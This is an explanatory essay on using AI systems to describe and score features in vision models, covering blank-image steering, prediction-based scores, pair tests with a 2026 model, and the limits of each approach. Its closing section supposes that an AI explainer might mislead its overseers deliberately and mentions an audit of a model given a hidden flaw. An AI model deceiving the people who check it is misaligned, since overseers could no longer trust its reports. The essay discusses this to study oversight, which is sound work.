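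MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns against relying on such comparisons. The agent built for that paper seemed to match experts on six tasks that involved explaining parts of a network. On closer examination, some of the experts' explanations were subjective or incomplete, and the agent could have recalled or guessed published findings. An AI system might similarly describe InceptionV1's curve detectors well because its training data included descriptions of them.

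Experiments also take time. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a version of MAIA can run up to 25 rounds of experiments for each feature. A dictionary of 8,192 features would then need up to about 200,000 rounds.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that a simpler method, the weighted sums of concepts mentioned earlier, gave the best descriptions overall, ahead of recent methods based on language models. This may be because it is meant to account for a unit's whole range of activation.

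### Describing a blank image

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* tests a method that needs no photographs. It uses vision-language models, in which a vision network turns an image into activations and a language model answers questions about it. The researchers give the vision network a plain white image. In one layer, they add the direction *d* of an SAE feature to the activations *h* of every patch:

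new *h* = *h* + *αd*

The number *α* sets the strength. The language model then describes the image as if the feature were there. If *d* stands for folded ears, the description might be "a soft, folded flap of fur".

To score a description, the researchers had an image generator draw it and checked whether the drawing activated the feature more than a random photograph did. The table shows how often it did for two models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. The photographs had heatmaps marking where the feature was active.

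| What the language model saw | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image with the feature added | 67.5% | 65.5% |
| Five top photographs | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Five top photographs with the feature amplified | 83.8% | 83.3% |

The blank image worked less well than photographs, but combining the two worked best. The blank image also avoids the common mistake of describing something that only happens to appear alongside what the feature represents. For one feature, the top photographs led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the blank image led to one of dense, intertwining branches with small berries. The feature seems to represent the branches rather than the birds.

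Descriptions from the blank image improved when the researchers used larger language models, going from 4 billion parameters to 12 and 27 billion. This is encouraging, but the score is too lenient to show progress on fine distinctions. If a feature responds only to folded ears, a drawing of almost any dog may activate it more than a random photograph of a lorry would. The language model also has to put the feature into words, which may be impossible if the feature is an alien abstraction.

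### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Chiaburu and colleagues score an explanation by how well an AI system can use it to predict a feature's activation. They adapted this approach from research on language models. It has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the activations for image patches.
2. Divide each photograph into a grid of 4 by 4 squares and have an AI system, LLaVA, write a caption for each square.
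3. Take five of the ten photographs that activate a feature most. Give a language model, Gemma, the captions of their 80 squares along with the feature's activation in each, on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemma writes a one-sentence explanation.
4. Give Gemma this explanation and the captions for the other five top photographs and five random ones. Gemma predicts the activation in each of the 160 squares.
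5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

When the researchers shuffled the captions at random, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions do carry useful information.

An explanation can score well and still be incomplete. Gemma explained one feature as a response to green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations. Yet one of the example squares it was given showed blue sky and clouds, and activated the feature more strongly (6) than a square of lush grass (5). The explanation leaves out the sky but still scores well because vegetation predicts most of the variation in the test squares.

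### How well does the score match people's?

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the score with people's performance using the survey on branches and water mentioned earlier. They kept 16 of the 21 participants, leaving out those who gave no usable explanation. Participants saw the photographs themselves, with activations simplified to low, medium or high, and did both of Gemma's tasks. The table shows the correlation between predicted and real activations.

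| Feature | Gemma | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Gemma did better than people even though it was given only captions. But people varied widely, especially for water. They also had little time, since the whole survey took about 25 minutes. One participant saw a clear difference between low and medium activation but none between medium and high.

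The researchers then compared Gemma's scores with people's for individual photographs. Six of the 20 photographs in the prediction task did not activate the feature, so they could not calculate a correlation for these. Gemma recognised four of the six, and seven of the 16 people did better. For the other 14 photographs, the correlation was 0.62, but with so few photographs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

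This gives the score only limited support. It suggests that Gemma and people find the same photographs easy, but not that they find the same features easy. To show the latter, researchers would need to test people on many features, including some that Gemma explains badly.

### Different scores, different answers

Across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and photographs, this prediction score did not correlate with how similar a feature's top images look. The average prediction score for a combination ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The combination with the highest prediction score had one of the lowest image similarity scores. The combination with the most similar images had a prediction score of only 0.16.

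Whether SAEs appear to help depends on which score is used. In the last layer of a DINO model, single units scored slightly higher than SAE features on image similarity (0.060 compared with 0.050) but lower on prediction (0.28 compared with 0.35).

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single standard measure of an SAE's structure can show whether a vision SAE is interpretable. In theory, sparser features should go with more distinct directions, but in these experiments sparser SAEs tended to have nearly duplicate directions. Only three pairs of measures were strongly correlated, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from what was expected.

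### How a caption can lose a terrier's ear

The most common words in Gemma's explanations were mostly generic. The captions are a likely cause, because Gemma can't use any detail that LLaVA leaves out of them. LLaVA was instructed to describe textures, shapes and colours concisely, and it received only a small part of the photograph at a time.

Suppose that the ear detector responds only to the folded ear of a Norfolk terrier, and that the captions and activations for four squares are:

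| Square | Caption | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk terrier's ear | A dog's ear with short brown fur | 8 | 8 |
| Norwich terrier's ear | A dog's ear with short brown fur | 0 | 8 |
| Lawn | Green grass | 0 | 0 |
| Sky | Blue sky with clouds | 0 | 0 |

The captions for the two ears are accurate but identical, so Gemma would probably explain the feature as "dogs' ears" and predict the same activation for both. The explanation would still score a correlation of 0.58, higher than the average for any of the 27 combinations, even though it wouldn't mention the only thing that separates the breeds.

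A better language model can't recover what the captions omit. When Chiaburu and colleagues tried several versions of Gemma 4, the score rose from 0.20 with 2 billion parameters to 0.33 with 4 billion, but was no higher with 26 billion. They suggest giving the photographs directly to a newer model.

### Do newer models do better without captions?

*From Activation to Intervention* did this with GPT-5.6-Terra, which OpenAI released in July 2026. The researchers picked 1,000 features for each combination of vision model and photograph collection. For each feature, they found five pairs of photographs that the vision model represented as very similar overall but that activated the feature to very different degrees. GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the photograph in each pair with the higher activation. This task is much more like telling two terriers apart than the usual forced-choice task is.

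The table shows its accuracy for features of DINOv3. The birds are from the larger of two collections. For the last row, GPT-5.6-Terra also saw versions of the top photographs in which the researchers had weakened or strengthened the feature.

| Evidence | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top photographs | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top and bottom photographs | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
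| Top, bottom and edited photographs | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the descriptions after looking at the top photographs, yet it did worse with its own descriptions than with the photographs. In a smaller test, it wrote a one-sentence description based on all the evidence in the last row. It scored 67.1% with that description and 72.9% with the pictures. So the model could use some information that it didn't put into one sentence. A longer description might preserve more of it.

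Edited photographs can make a description more precise. One feature seemed to respond to pale tail feathers, but it might instead have responded to the tail's position or to birds in flight. Strengthening the feature in a photograph turned the tail whiter, which suggested that it responds to colour. But when the researchers ran edited photographs back through the vision model, the targeted feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

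The study also found that two common scores miss fine detail. One uses CLIP to compare a description with the image, and the other measures how much the described region overlaps the region where the feature is active. Both scores hardly changed when descriptions were based on better evidence, even though GPT-5.6-Terra's predictions improved.

Even with all this evidence, a 2026 model made the wrong choice for about a quarter of the bird and car pairs. No people took the test, so we don't know whether they would do better.

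### Checking an explanation without understanding it

A person can check an explanation without understanding the feature. Suppose an AI system produces the explanation that the ear detector responds to a particular angle of the fold, and a second system uses this to predict activations almost perfectly. Anyone can confirm the result by using an ordinary program to compare the predictions with the network's real activations. But someone who can't see the angle still couldn't predict the detector's activation on a new photograph, and would be trusting the second system because its past predictions were right.

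An AI system's explanation of a feature can be useful even to someone who can't do the classifier's task. For example, it might reveal that a feature in a dog-breed classifier responds to the lawn behind the dogs. Someone who can't tell the breeds apart could then remove the feature and see whether the classifier gets better or worse.

When AI systems both write and test explanations, a high score doesn't show that people can use those explanations. Chiaburu and colleagues used the same model for both tasks, and it may interpret its own phrases differently from how a person would. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which designs interpretable models for AI systems to read, acknowledges that it is unclear how well its AI-based tests measure what people understand. To find out whether people can use the explanations, researchers would have to ask them to predict activations from them.

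An explanation can also be useful to a program even if it is partly false. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a method for language models called the natural language autoencoder. One model describes a list of activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on three of Anthropic's Claude models and found the descriptions readable and informative. But the descriptions also contained false claims about the text the model was processing, and further training did not make these claims less common.

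### Can explanations keep pace with the models?

Hubinger hoped that an overseer with AI assistance could keep understanding models as they become more capable. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He writes that Anthropic already uses AI to label features, and that the 30 million it has found may be only a small fraction of those in the model. People could never examine that many by hand. He also writes that Anthropic aims to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

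For this to work, AI systems have to get better at explaining features at least as fast as features become harder to explain. The improvement with larger language models in the blank-image study is a good sign. Results from an earlier OpenAI study of units in language models (2023), summarised in Bau Lab's research notes *Automated Interpretability*, are less encouraging. Explanations improved slowly as the explaining model grew, but their scores fell sharply as the model being explained grew. Units that mix several features could explain part of the decline.

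### Who checks the explainer?

People who can't understand a feature have to trust the AI system that explains it. That system is also a neural network with features that nobody fully understands, so explaining those features would take another system. It might miss the same things as the model it explains, or mislead people deliberately. Amodei points out that asking a model whether it is deceptive is unreliable, which is one reason to look inside it. But if another AI system reports what is inside, people have to decide whether to believe that system.

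People can test the explainer's predictions instead of simply trusting its explanations, which works well if the tests include the right cases. The "dogs' ears" explanation above would fail on pairs of Norfolk and Norwich terriers, but it does well when most of the other squares show grass and sky. Someone other than the explainer should therefore choose the test images, and they need to know which comparisons matter.

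Researchers can also compare explanations from different methods. In the blank-image study, explanations based on top photographs were generally better when they resembled those based on the blank image. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign of a bad explanation, but matching explanations could share a mistake because the same language model wrote both.

A third option is to test the explainer on cases with known answers. MAIA's developers built artificial units whose correct descriptions they knew. Amodei describes a similar exercise, in which one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. These tests show whether an explainer can find things that people already understand, but not whether it is equally reliable about features that people don't.

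How serious this is depends on what people need to know. If an AI system says that a classifier recognises Norfolk terriers by their ears, anyone can cover the ears and see whether the classification changes. If it says that the classifier relies on a texture in the coat too faint to see, a program can remove the texture and measure the effect. If the classification changed, people could be confident that something in the coat matters, but they would still depend on AI systems to say what it is.
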